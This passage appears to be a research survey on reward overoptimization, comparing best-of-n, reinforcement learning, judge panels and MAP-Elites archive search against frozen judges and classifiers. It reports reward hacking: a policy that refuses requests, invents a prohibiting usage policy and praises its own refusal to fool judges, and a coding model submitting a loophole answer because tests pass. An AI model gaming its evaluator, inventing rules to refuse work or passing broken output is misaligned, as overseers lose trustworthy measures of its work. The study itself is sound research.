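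The potential gain in quality has a ceiling too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a proxy learned from M pairwise comparisons, in a model where responses have independent, normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation σ. No method of using the comparisons can raise the expected gold score by more than

σ√(2 · min{D, log(1 + 2pM)}),

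where D is the KL distance from the starting policy and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. With 64,000 comparisons and p = 1, the ceiling is about 4.8 standard deviations, however hard the search optimizes. Doubling it would take roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, multiplied by a constant. The exact ceiling doesn't carry over to a prompted language model, which can judge artifacts unlike any it has seen compared. The reasoning behind it does carry over: a frozen judge contains a limited amount of information about what people want, and search pressure beyond that has nothing useful to select on.

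### Averaging several judges

An obvious remedy is to average the scores of several judges so that their mistakes cancel. This works only for mistakes they don't share. If each judge's error has the same variance and any two errors have correlation ρ, Afrin and Shihab's analysis gives the average of J judges the same error variance as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them is worth more than 2. In Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5. That shrinks the search term in their bound by only 18%.

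Averaging the scores of five judges still helped somewhat on school mathematics problems. It overestimated the quality of the chosen answers less than single judges did, and it raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. This is a narrow test, because the generator could solve only 3% of the problems on a single attempt. No more elaborate way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average at picking correct answers.

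The errors that remain after averaging also can't be detected from the judges' scores. Suppose all the judges overrate stories with twist endings by two points. Their scores would be the same if the judges were accurate and readers liked those stories two points more. Afrin and Shihab proved that, in general, judges' scores alone can't identify an error that all the judges share. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors that differ from judge to judge, so a search that treats agreement as a sign of safety may select for the shared errors.

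Finding errors shared by all the judges being tested takes outside evidence, such as readers' ratings or an exact check. A stronger language model is a weak substitute, since any noise in its ratings looks just like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab compared two such models from different families. Their rankings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, a discouraging result for using a stronger model as the gold standard in open-ended search.

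### Dividing the draws among cells

The normal example can be extended to a search with an archive. The search makes 100,000 independent draws, which fall evenly into 1,000 cells, and the artifact with the highest proxy score in each cell becomes its elite. For now, we assume that an artifact's cell is unrelated to both its quality and the judge's error.

Each elite is then the best of 100. The average elite has a proxy score of 3.55 and a gold score of 1.77, so its gap is 1.77, compared with 3.10 for a single winner. But the top-scoring elite is the same artifact that would have won without any cells, so its proxy score is still 6.20 and its gold score 3.10. The archive's average therefore understates how inflated its top score is.

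The average falls mostly because the search keeps 1,000 artifacts, and the cells add very little to the reduction. If the search had ignored cells and kept the 1,000 highest scorers overall, their average proxy score would have been 3.77 and their average gold score 1.88. The gap between the two averages would have been only 0.11 larger than with cells.

Cells help much more when the judge favors one kind of artifact over another. If it overrates every frightening story by two points, a search for the highest scores overall will fill up with frightening stories. Within a cell of frightening stories, every story gets the same two points, so they cancel out, like the constant offset in Afrin and Shihab's second bound. A bias toward a trait that varies within cells, such as a twist ending, doesn't cancel out.

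They can also delay a fall. In the story example with a crossover at 260 draws, a single competition among 100,000 candidates would be far past the crossover, but a cell that had received 100 candidates would not have reached it. A search about two and a half times as long would bring the average cell to that point. Easily reached cells would get there sooner, and rarely visited ones later.

If the archive instead accepts anything above a fixed score that only 1% of draws exceed, the accepted artifacts will have an average gap of 1.88 whether the search makes a thousand draws or a billion, because a longer search admits more artifacts without becoming more selective. Milder selection among a fixed set of candidates can also help. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) analyze a version of best-of-n that picks a candidate at random, with higher scorers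 more likely to be chosen, and find that this reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

### What inheritance adds

When a search breeds new candidates from earlier winners, its draws are no longer independent. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this case in a footnote but leave it out of their models.

Afrin and Shihab extend their bounds to adaptive search, in which each proposal may depend on all the earlier artifacts and scores. The extension requires that, given this history, the judge's error on the next candidate still averages zero (after removing the offset) and still obeys the same limit on its tails. The history must therefore not help predict which way the judge will err next.

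An archive can easily break this condition, because offspring can inherit the features that the judge overrates. If the judge gave a story a 9 because of its twist ending and the new version keeps that ending, anyone who knew the readers' opinion of the parent could predict the judge's error on the new version. The bound then doesn't apply, however many candidates the search has scored.

A formula from animal breeding shows roughly how much difference this makes. The change in a population's mean per generation, in standard deviations, is the selection intensity multiplied by the heritability. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the chosen parents' average lies above the population's, and it is 1.40 when the top fifth become parents. Heritability is the fraction of the parents' advantage that their offspring keep. With a heritability of 0.5, the mean rises by 0.7 standard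 deviations per generation, or 14 over 20 generations if the variance stays constant.

Best-of-n sampling would need about 10⁴⁴ draws from the original population to find one artifact that far out, a KL distance of about 100 nats. A breeding population of 1,000 raises its average that far with 20,000 judge calls, whereas the best of 20,000 independent draws would be only about 4 standard deviations above the mean. The number of judge calls can therefore badly understate search pressure once artifacts inherit from each other. Gao and colleagues note a similar contrast between best-of-n, which searches close to the initial policy, and reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the result of the last. An archive search looks more like reinforcement learning in this respect.

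The formula describes the proxy score, and how quality changes depends on what the offspring inherit. In the normal example, 14 standard deviations of the proxy score equal 19.8 points.

| What offspring inherit | Rise in mean proxy score | Rise in mean gold score | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the quality, none of the error | 19.8 | 19.8 | 0 |
| Half of each | 19.8 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| All of the error, none of the quality | 19.8 | 0 | 19.8 |

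The top row fits a judge whose errors are random from one scoring to the next. A parent may be chosen because an error raised its score, but its offspring don't inherit that error, so repeated selection filters such errors out. Breeding then resists the judge's errors much better than best-of-n does. The middle row fits a judge that overrates lasting features of the text. In this case the mean gap reaches 9.9 points, more than twice the 4.45 that Afrin and Shihab's bound would allow for 20,000 candidates if its condition held.

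The gold score doesn't fall in any of these cases because the example still assumes that quality and error keep the same simple relationship at any distance from the start. That assumption is hard to believe at 14 standard deviations. The population's mean passes the best of 100,000 independent draws in the seventh generation, and testing the judge by ordinary sampling would not have shown how it behaves beyond that point. Inheritance is dangerous mainly because it can quickly carry a search into regions where extremal effects occur.

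A language model that writes the new versions breaks the formula's assumptions in several ways, some of which slow the search. The model tends to pull an unusual parent back towards ordinary text. If each generation loses a tenth of its accumulated lead as a result, the mean rises by only 5.5 standard deviations over 20 generations and can never rise by more than 6.3. Best-of-n would still need tens of millions of draws to match 5.5. Variance is also unlikely to stay constant, because a model that keeps rewriting similar parents may produce increasingly similar offspring. A scale from 1 to 10 may also have no room for a rise of 14 standard deviations.

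MAP-Elites also selects less strongly than a breeder who keeps the top fifth, since even low-scoring elites can become parents. But the basic algorithm never rescores an elite, so a solution with a lucky score, which breeding would have filtered out, can hold its cell indefinitely. Rescoring elites periodically would correct lucky scores, but not errors that the judge repeats.

Other departures from the breeding formula speed up the search. The formula assumes that variation is blind, so offspring are as likely to fall short of what they inherit as to exceed it. A language model can identify the parent's strengths and deliberately improve on it, which may raise quality faster than the formula predicts. If the model shares the judge's biases, it may also add features that the judge overrates, and the error will then grow even without selection.

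Which of these tendencies is stronger depends largely on how much of the judge's error passes from parent to offspring. Researchers could estimate this inheritance by having readers and the judge rate the same parents and their unselected offspring. If the offspring of overrated parents are also overrated, the search is accumulating the judge's errors along with whatever quality it finds.

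## Overoptimization curves measured on reward models

The curve behind the analogy comes from experiments that Gao and colleagues published in 2022. As an optimizer raised the proxy score, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fit the results with two short formulas, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning. Later researchers found the same pattern with other training methods and other kinds of judge. They also found cases where the gold score never rises, and one where it appears not to fall, but only because the optimizer's outputs mislead the gold judge too.

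### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. A language model wrote pairs of responses to everyday instructions, the gold model scored both, and the researchers labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, held out a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

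They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient algorithm. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. The gold model scored the results but had no influence on the optimization. They rescaled the gold scores so that the unoptimized model's responses averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

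### Measuring distance from the starting model

The horizontal axis of the curves is d, the square root of the KL distance between the optimized model and the starting one. Taking the square root makes sense because the limit on the gain in gold score is proportional to d. If gold scores lie between 0 and some maximum R, a model at KL distance K can beat the starting model by at most R·√(K/2), as Aminian and colleagues point out.

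For best-of-n sampling, a short derivation gives the KL formula introduced earlier. Suppose we rank every possible response from 0 to 1 by its proxy score, so that a random response is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of n draws has a rank with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL distance is the average logarithm of that density over the winners, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so

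KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Aminian and colleagues treat this as an upper bound that is exact only under certain assumptions. Ties are one reason the true distance can be smaller. If a judge gives its top mark to a tenth of all stories and the search picks at random among those, the KL distance never exceeds log 10, or 2.3 nats, even with a million draws.

Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers estimate the distance from samples during training. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

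### The two formulas

If R(d) is the gain in gold score at distance d, the formulas are

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Each method has its own coefficients α and β, fitted to the data. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back. This pull grows in proportion to d under best-of-n but only with log d under reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement learning curve bends over much more slowly.

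The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β·exp(α/β − 1).

Suppose, using invented coefficients, that β = 0.2 for both methods, while α = 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e², or about 7.4, which corresponds to about 55 nats.

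| KL distance (nats) | Draws needed for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 3.6 | 100 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | out of reach | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 403 | out of reach | – | 0 |

The best-of-n curve is very flat near its peak. The best of 100 draws has 94% of the largest possible gain, and going from 1,400 draws to 60,000 loses only 7% of that maximum. A researcher who measured the gold score only at 100 and 60,000 draws would find almost the same value and might well conclude that the curve had leveled off, when it had risen and then started to fall.

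The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted new results. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, and the formula still fit. The reinforcement learning formula has a weaker basis. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small distances. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but this extrapolated worse. They also tried replacing it with a power of d, but the best fits had exponents so small that the curve nearly matched the logarithmic one.

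The proxy score was harder to predict because it rose roughly in a straight line with d but curved enough that no simple formula fit it well. This makes score inflation hard to forecast, since the gap between the scores depends on both and the formulas cover only one.

### Averages and single questions

The curves are smooth because they average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also give results for a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest score from a small proxy. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado, and its proxy score was 0.90, up from 0.23 for the sponge, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole answer above "A sponge", though few people would.

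A cell in an archive is more like this riddle than like the average, because it holds one elite at a time and its gold score can rise or fall sharply whenever that elite is replaced. If the curve exists in archive search, it may be visible only in an average over many cells or runs.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. The best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every proxy size and vary only β. Small changes in β have large effects because the peak depends on it exponentially. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400 and raises the gain there from 1.48 to 3.01.

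With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no simple rule. Training on four times as many comparisons helped considerably, while going over the same comparisons four times didn't help.

Aouad and colleagues returned to this question in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. This maximum grew linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, much like their theoretical ceiling. The fit was very good, although a plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxy. The relationship also held when they reweighted the sampled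 responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. They did not test it with human preferences or by training a policy.

Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the size of the model being optimized had little effect on overoptimization. The larger model started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is surprising because a more capable model might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. The comparison is weak evidence about modern generators, since it covers only two sizes, both small by today's standards.

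A KL penalty didn't help much either. It made the gold score settle earlier, much as early stopping would, but the score at any given KL distance was no higher than without the penalty. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Refreshing the reward model

A common remedy for overoptimization is to collect new comparisons on the optimized model's responses, train a new reward model on them, and carry on. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. Suppose that k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, that the distances add up, and that α and β stay the same. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

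R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refreshing the model therefore adds β·d·log k. In the example, splitting the 55 nats into four rounds would raise the gain from 1.48 to about 3.5. Each additional round adds less than the last, and the formula must break down when the rounds become very short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the remedy of retraining the reward model in each of four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters in most runs. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After further rounds, the gold score stayed positive even at that distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds,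 and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best.

The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, but the policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiments did best when every round restarted from the original model. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized in the first two rounds and never recovered. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. By then its outputs had also become less varied, which gave later training a narrower range of outputs to learn from.

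An archive search that refreshes its judge but keeps its elites resembles the runs that continued from the previous policy. Unlike those runs, it can rescore the elites and discard those the new judge rates poorly. But rescoring doesn't bring back the good stories that overrated ones have already replaced, so a designer who plans to refresh the judge should probably save old versions of the archive.

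### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL distance than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and far more to overoptimize. In reinforcement learning, KL distance accumulates from step to step, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. Some of this KL distance may be unrelated to the reward, because a policy can change its style in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score but still add to the distance.

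When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. They concluded that KL distance is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods, though it works well within a single method.

Best-of-n overoptimizes much sooner than reinforcement learning when optimization is measured in nats, but the difference is modest when it is measured in proxy score. A claim that archive search exploits a judge faster than gradient training therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

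### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same human comparisons, making each preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The trained model still implies a reward, which is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before. No optimizer queries this reward, so it might seem safe from overoptimization.

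Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms still overoptimize. They used three of these algorithms, each at seven strengths of KL constraint, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4, the gold judge, compared the models' summaries with human ones. The models' win rates rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. Under loose constraints, the best model often appeared a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

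The reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. So the data support a hump-shaped curve but aren't enough to choose between the two formulas. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the three algorithms. Model size mattered more here than it had for Gao and colleagues, perhaps because in direct alignment the same model is both the policy and the reward model.

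### Later work on best-of-n

A single hump is the usual pattern in experiments, but it isn't guaranteed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states a theorem that the expected gold score under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, for any true reward that is bounded and nonnegative. The theorem can't be right in such generality. Suppose readers like the 90% of stories that the judge ranks lowest, dislike the next 9.9%, like the next 0.099%, and dislike the top 0.001%. The chance that they like the winner is 90% for a single draw, 7% for the best of 30, 92% for the best of 3,000, and practically zero for the best of a million, so the curve turns twice. Such a judge, with one common flaw and one very rare one, would be odd but not inconceivable. A falling gold score may therefore recover and then fall again.

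Other experiments suggest what causes the fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall under ordinary best-of-n sampling. The researchers then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and lowered the score of any response whose features it predicted poorly. With this penalty, results kept improving as n grew. This supports the extremal explanation that Gao and colleagues favored, in which the proxy fails on responses unlike its training data. It's also bad news for open-ended search, because the penalty steers selection towards typical responses and open-ended search is meant to find atypical ones.

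A gentler option is the randomized version of best-of-n that Aminian and colleagues analyzed. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, found that larger values of n favored actions whose predicted scores were too high. Randomized selection among 75 candidates helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion across all error types.

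### Language models and tests as the proxy

An interestingness judge is more like the judges in some recent experiments than like a classic reward model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge to score responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller language models on those scores, then used these models as judges in reinforcement learning. Some of the smaller judges scored responses immediately, and others reasoned in writing first.

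With judges that did not reason, the gold score rose and fell much as it had in 2022. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge gave them lower scores. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented the decline. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent it either, and neither did giving the judge a detailed marking guide written by the gold judge for each instruction.

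With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, but one policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add a note praising its own refusal. The researchers found this trick in all 100 responses they inspected. It fooled the gold judge even after they rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time in a public benchmark.

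This is a serious problem for using a model as the gold standard. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, and judges trained without it led to ordinary overoptimization. The reasoning judges and the gold judge therefore probably shared a blind spot, so a policy that exploited it would score higher with both. An archive search checked only by a stronger language model could show a healthy-looking, rising curve for the same reason.

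A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict whether its policies would show the decline. The largest non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the smaller of the two main reasoning judges did (0.88 versus 0.86 on a standard measure), yet only the non-reasoning judge's policies declined.

The initial rise is not guaranteed either. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school mathematics problems, with the reward coming from frozen language models that answered whether a solution was correct. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, one policy's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of policy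 and judge. Wang also trained the policies on true correctness to see whether any rise had been possible. The larger policy gained about 5 points and the smaller one had no detectable gain. The missing rise was therefore due partly to the judges and partly to training too short to produce much improvement.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an even clearer case of inflation, in a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy built from surface features of the text. These features were unrelated to correctness. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed around zero throughout.

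Programming tests, by contrast, can produce the full curve. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a test suite with three deliberate loopholes. The model's pass rate on this proxy rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Its written reasoning also changed during training. In one example, at step 40 it treated an object coded to compare equal to everything as a valid answer. By step 140 it wrote that this did not solve the problem, but submitted it because the tests would pass.

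These results suggest that the early rise in gold score depends on how much real improvement is easy to make. An archive search usually starts with empty cells and weak first attempts, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, so we might expect its gold score to rise at first even with a mediocre judge. If the search started from an archive of good human stories, its gold score could decline from the start.

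### From reward models to archives

Researchers need a replacement for KL distance to plot the curve for an archive search, and it should reflect search pressure better than the number of judge calls does. The proxy score reached is a good candidate, because the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning were closest when plotted against it. But if the scale has a maximum, such as 9 out of 9, any change in the gold score after policies or elites reach it appears at a single point on the axis.

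Researchers could get around the ceiling by measuring how rarely the generator produces a story as good as an elite. They could draw 10,000 independent stories of the same kind from the generator and have the judge compare each with the elite. If the judge preferred only one in a thousand to the elite, the elite would match the top 0.1% of ordinary output. Selecting only that top 0.1% corresponds to a KL distance of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which allows a rough comparison with the best-of-n curves. The method stops working at about 9 nats, when no story in the pool beats the elite, and a search that generates new stories from its winners could pass that point early.

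There are decent reasons to expect the general shape of these curves to transfer to open-ended search. Best-of-n sampling overoptimizes without changing any weights, so the effect doesn't require gradient training. The decline in true quality has also appeared with several training methods and with proxies as different as reward models, language-model judges and test suites. Within a cell, MAP-Elites keeps the higher-scoring of two artifacts, which is much like best-of-n selection.

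The coefficients differed between best-of-n and reinforcement learning even when the proxy and the starting model were the same, and they shifted with the proxy's size and training data. An interestingness judge often has no comparison data of its own from which to estimate them. In an archive search, inheritance between parents and offspring, a demand for novelty, and uneven competition between cells could also change them. A small change in β can move the peak a long way, so the published curves are not a reliable guide to when to stop an archive search.

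Gao and colleagues did not claim to cover other optimizers. They listed several as future work, including other reinforcement learning algorithms and relatives of best-of-n such as beam search, but their examples did not include evolutionary search. Their method would suit evolutionary search well, though. A researcher could run MAP-Elites against a small proxy trained on a larger model's preferences, save the archive at regular intervals, and have the larger model score the same cells each time. People would still have to read a sample of the elites, in case the search had found outputs that both models overrate.

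## Evolution against frozen image and molecule classifiers

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) described a similar experiment eight years before the reward-model curves appeared. The researchers used MAP-Elites with a frozen image classifier as the judge. They had hoped to evolve recognizable pictures, but the archive filled with static and abstract patterns that the classifier labeled as familiar objects, often with near certainty. Drug researchers later saw a similar problem when they optimized molecules against classifiers. While disputing its cause, they developed a test that could also be applied to open-ended search.

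### One cell for each class

A classifier of this kind takes an image and returns a confidence for each of its classes, and the confidences add up to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues gave the archive one cell per class and scored images in each cell by the classifier's confidence in that class. Each new image competed in every cell and could take over several, whereas a new story in the nine-cell grid competes in only one.

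The two main classifiers were strong for their time. LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, got 0.94% of its test images wrong. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, was trained on 1.3 million images, but its top guess was wrong 42.6% of the time.

The search against the digit classifier started from random static and changed individual pixels. In fewer than 50 generations, every run had produced images that the classifier labeled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence, though none of them looked like a digit.

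The proxy score rose almost to its maximum with no improvement in what it was supposed to measure. This is extreme score inflation but not overoptimization, because the gold score (whether a person can recognize the digit) could not fall. The search started from random static, which is about as unlike a digit as an image can be. The researchers also judged recognizability by eye and didn't track it across generations, so the study has no gold curve.

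### How the encoding steers the search

An archive search can exploit an error only if it can generate an artifact that triggers the error. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways of encoding an image. The direct encoding stores each pixel's values as separate numbers that mutate independently. The indirect encoding uses a pattern-producing network, a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its color. One network draws the whole image, so a single mutation can add stripes or make the left half mirror the right. Picbreeder's users had bred recognizable images with similar networks, so the encoding could produce images that really resembled at least some classes.

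| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Raw pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Pattern-producing networks | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Raw pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | Pattern-producing networks | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The encoding hardly mattered for digits but made a large difference for photographs, although raw-pixel evolution still reached at least 99% confidence in 45 of the 1,000 photograph classes. The classifier's median confidence was 60.3% for real photographs and 86.7% for those it labeled correctly. A designer who saw only the scores would therefore have mistaken the pattern networks' archive for a set of excellent pictures.

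The classifier and its errors were the same in both cases, but the search found those errors more often with pattern networks. A raw image consists of nearly 200,000 numbers, and random changes to some of them almost never form a patch of color or a row of buttons. Pattern networks often produce such features, and these raised the classifier's confidence. The evolved starfish has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the baseball has red stitching on white, and the remote control has a grid of buttons. The search needed to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the other 999. Many images also repeat one motif. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the confidence often dropped slightly, so the repetition was not just a by-product of the encoding.

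This complicates the argument that a fluent generator protects its judge from exploitation. The more capable encoding could make good pictures, but it was also much better at exploiting the classifier. Similarly, a language model that writes readable stories may give a search far more ways to raise the judge's score than random typing would. The model protects the judge only if it can produce good work about as easily as it produces the superficial features that the judge rewards.

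Dividing the archive into cells didn't protect the judge either. The search still found high-scoring patterns for most of the 1,000 classes. Within a run, related classes tended to get similar images. Three kinds of lizard shared one type of pattern, and three kinds of small, fluffy dog shared another. Separate runs found different patterns for the same classes, which suggests each class had several weak points.

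Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to exploit. The ImageNet photograph collection has many more classes for them than for most things, so the classifier may have learned them better. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the search had trouble finding an image that scored high for one breed of spaniel without also scoring high for another, since the confidences must add up to 100%. If so, a judge that has to choose between close alternatives may be harder to exploit than one that scores each artifact alone.

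### Following the gradient instead

Gradient ascent on the image also finds such errors. Nguyen and colleagues took the average training image, added faint noise, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the classifier's confidence in one class. For 20 example classes, they reached 99.99% confidence with images that were mostly unrecognizable.

Raw-pixel evolution reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, which suggests that the gradient made the classifier's errors much easier to find. This is because a gradient gives a useful direction of change for every pixel at once, while a mutation shows only whether one random change helped. But the results can't be compared directly, because the starting images differed and the gradient results cover 20 example classes, while the evolution median covers 1,000.

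The result is also weak evidence about how selection compares with reinforcement learning. Gradient ascent on an image uses the classifier's internal weights, while policy-gradient training, like evolution, normally uses only the scores. A better encoding alone raised evolution's median from 22% to 88%, without gradients.

The researchers made the gradient images more recognizable by shrinking the pixel values slightly at every step, and the average confidence was then 98.6%. With stronger blurring and smaller steps, many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some of the images became clearer. So the constraints lowered the proxy score a little and seem to have raised the gold score somewhat.

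### Second opinions and retraining

A second classifier can show how much an exploit depends on the judge it was evolved against. Nguyen and colleagues evolved 1,000 images against each of two photograph classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. When they gave each set to the other classifier, about 64% of the images kept the same top label, but only 6% received at least 99% confidence from both. Among the images with matching labels, about 97% scored higher with the classifier that had guided the search. With two different architectures, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, between 17% and 21% of the images kept their label. That is far above chance with 1,000 classes, so even classifiers with different architectures shared some errors.

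The researchers then used the average confidence of three classifiers as the score in the search. After 4,000 generations, the median score was 65.2%, and 231 of the 1,000 classes still had images that scored 90% or more. Using three classifiers made exploitation harder but didn't prevent it, as one would expect from classifiers that share some errors. Two of the three had very similar architectures, so a more varied panel might have done better.

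These results suggest that an extra judge may be more useful outside the search than inside it. GoogLeNet gave a different label to about four fifths of the images that had fooled AlexNet, which would have been a strong warning. Once a classifier is added to the panel, the search also selects for images that fool it, so that classifier can no longer serve as an independent check.

Another remedy is to train a new classifier on the images that fooled the old one. Nguyen and colleagues added evolved images to the training set as an extra "fooling" class, trained a new classifier, and ran evolution again. On digits, they built a series of 15 classifiers this way. The median confidence dropped to 72.5% for one classifier and 76.1% for another, but it recovered with the next classifier each time and ended at 99.15%. By then, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images.

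Retraining the photograph classifier once with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers also gave the new classifier 70 recognizable images from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the extra class. They count these as correct because the images did come from pattern networks, but a judge that did the same would be wrongly rejecting good artifacts. Some of the fall in confidence may therefore have come from rejecting the generator's style rather than from recognizing objects such as starfish more accurately. A designer who retrains a story judge on one language model's hollow stories runs the same risk, and should check that the new judge still accepts that model's good stories.

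### The same set-up as a creative engine

Nguyen and colleagues also entered some of the fooling images in a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming. The jury accepted the images and gave them an award. It accepted 35.5% of all submissions and gave awards to 21.3%.

In companion work, the same three researchers presented this combination of MAP-Elites and a frozen classifier as an "Innovation Engine", a program meant to produce a stream of interesting artifacts. In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune describe its output as novel images, many of which resembled creative depictions of real objects.

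The two accounts are compatible because they imply different gold scores. An image that nobody would recognize as a starfish can still be a good abstract picture. But the award doesn't show that the classifier's confidence tracked artistic merit, since the researchers chose which images to submit and the jury didn't compare those images with ones from earlier in the run.

*Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) points out that early Innovation Engines used the same network to define the cells and to score quality. A single classification error can therefore place an orange-and-blue pattern in the "starfish" cell and also make it that cell's elite. The paper explores keeping the two measures separate when evolving sounds.

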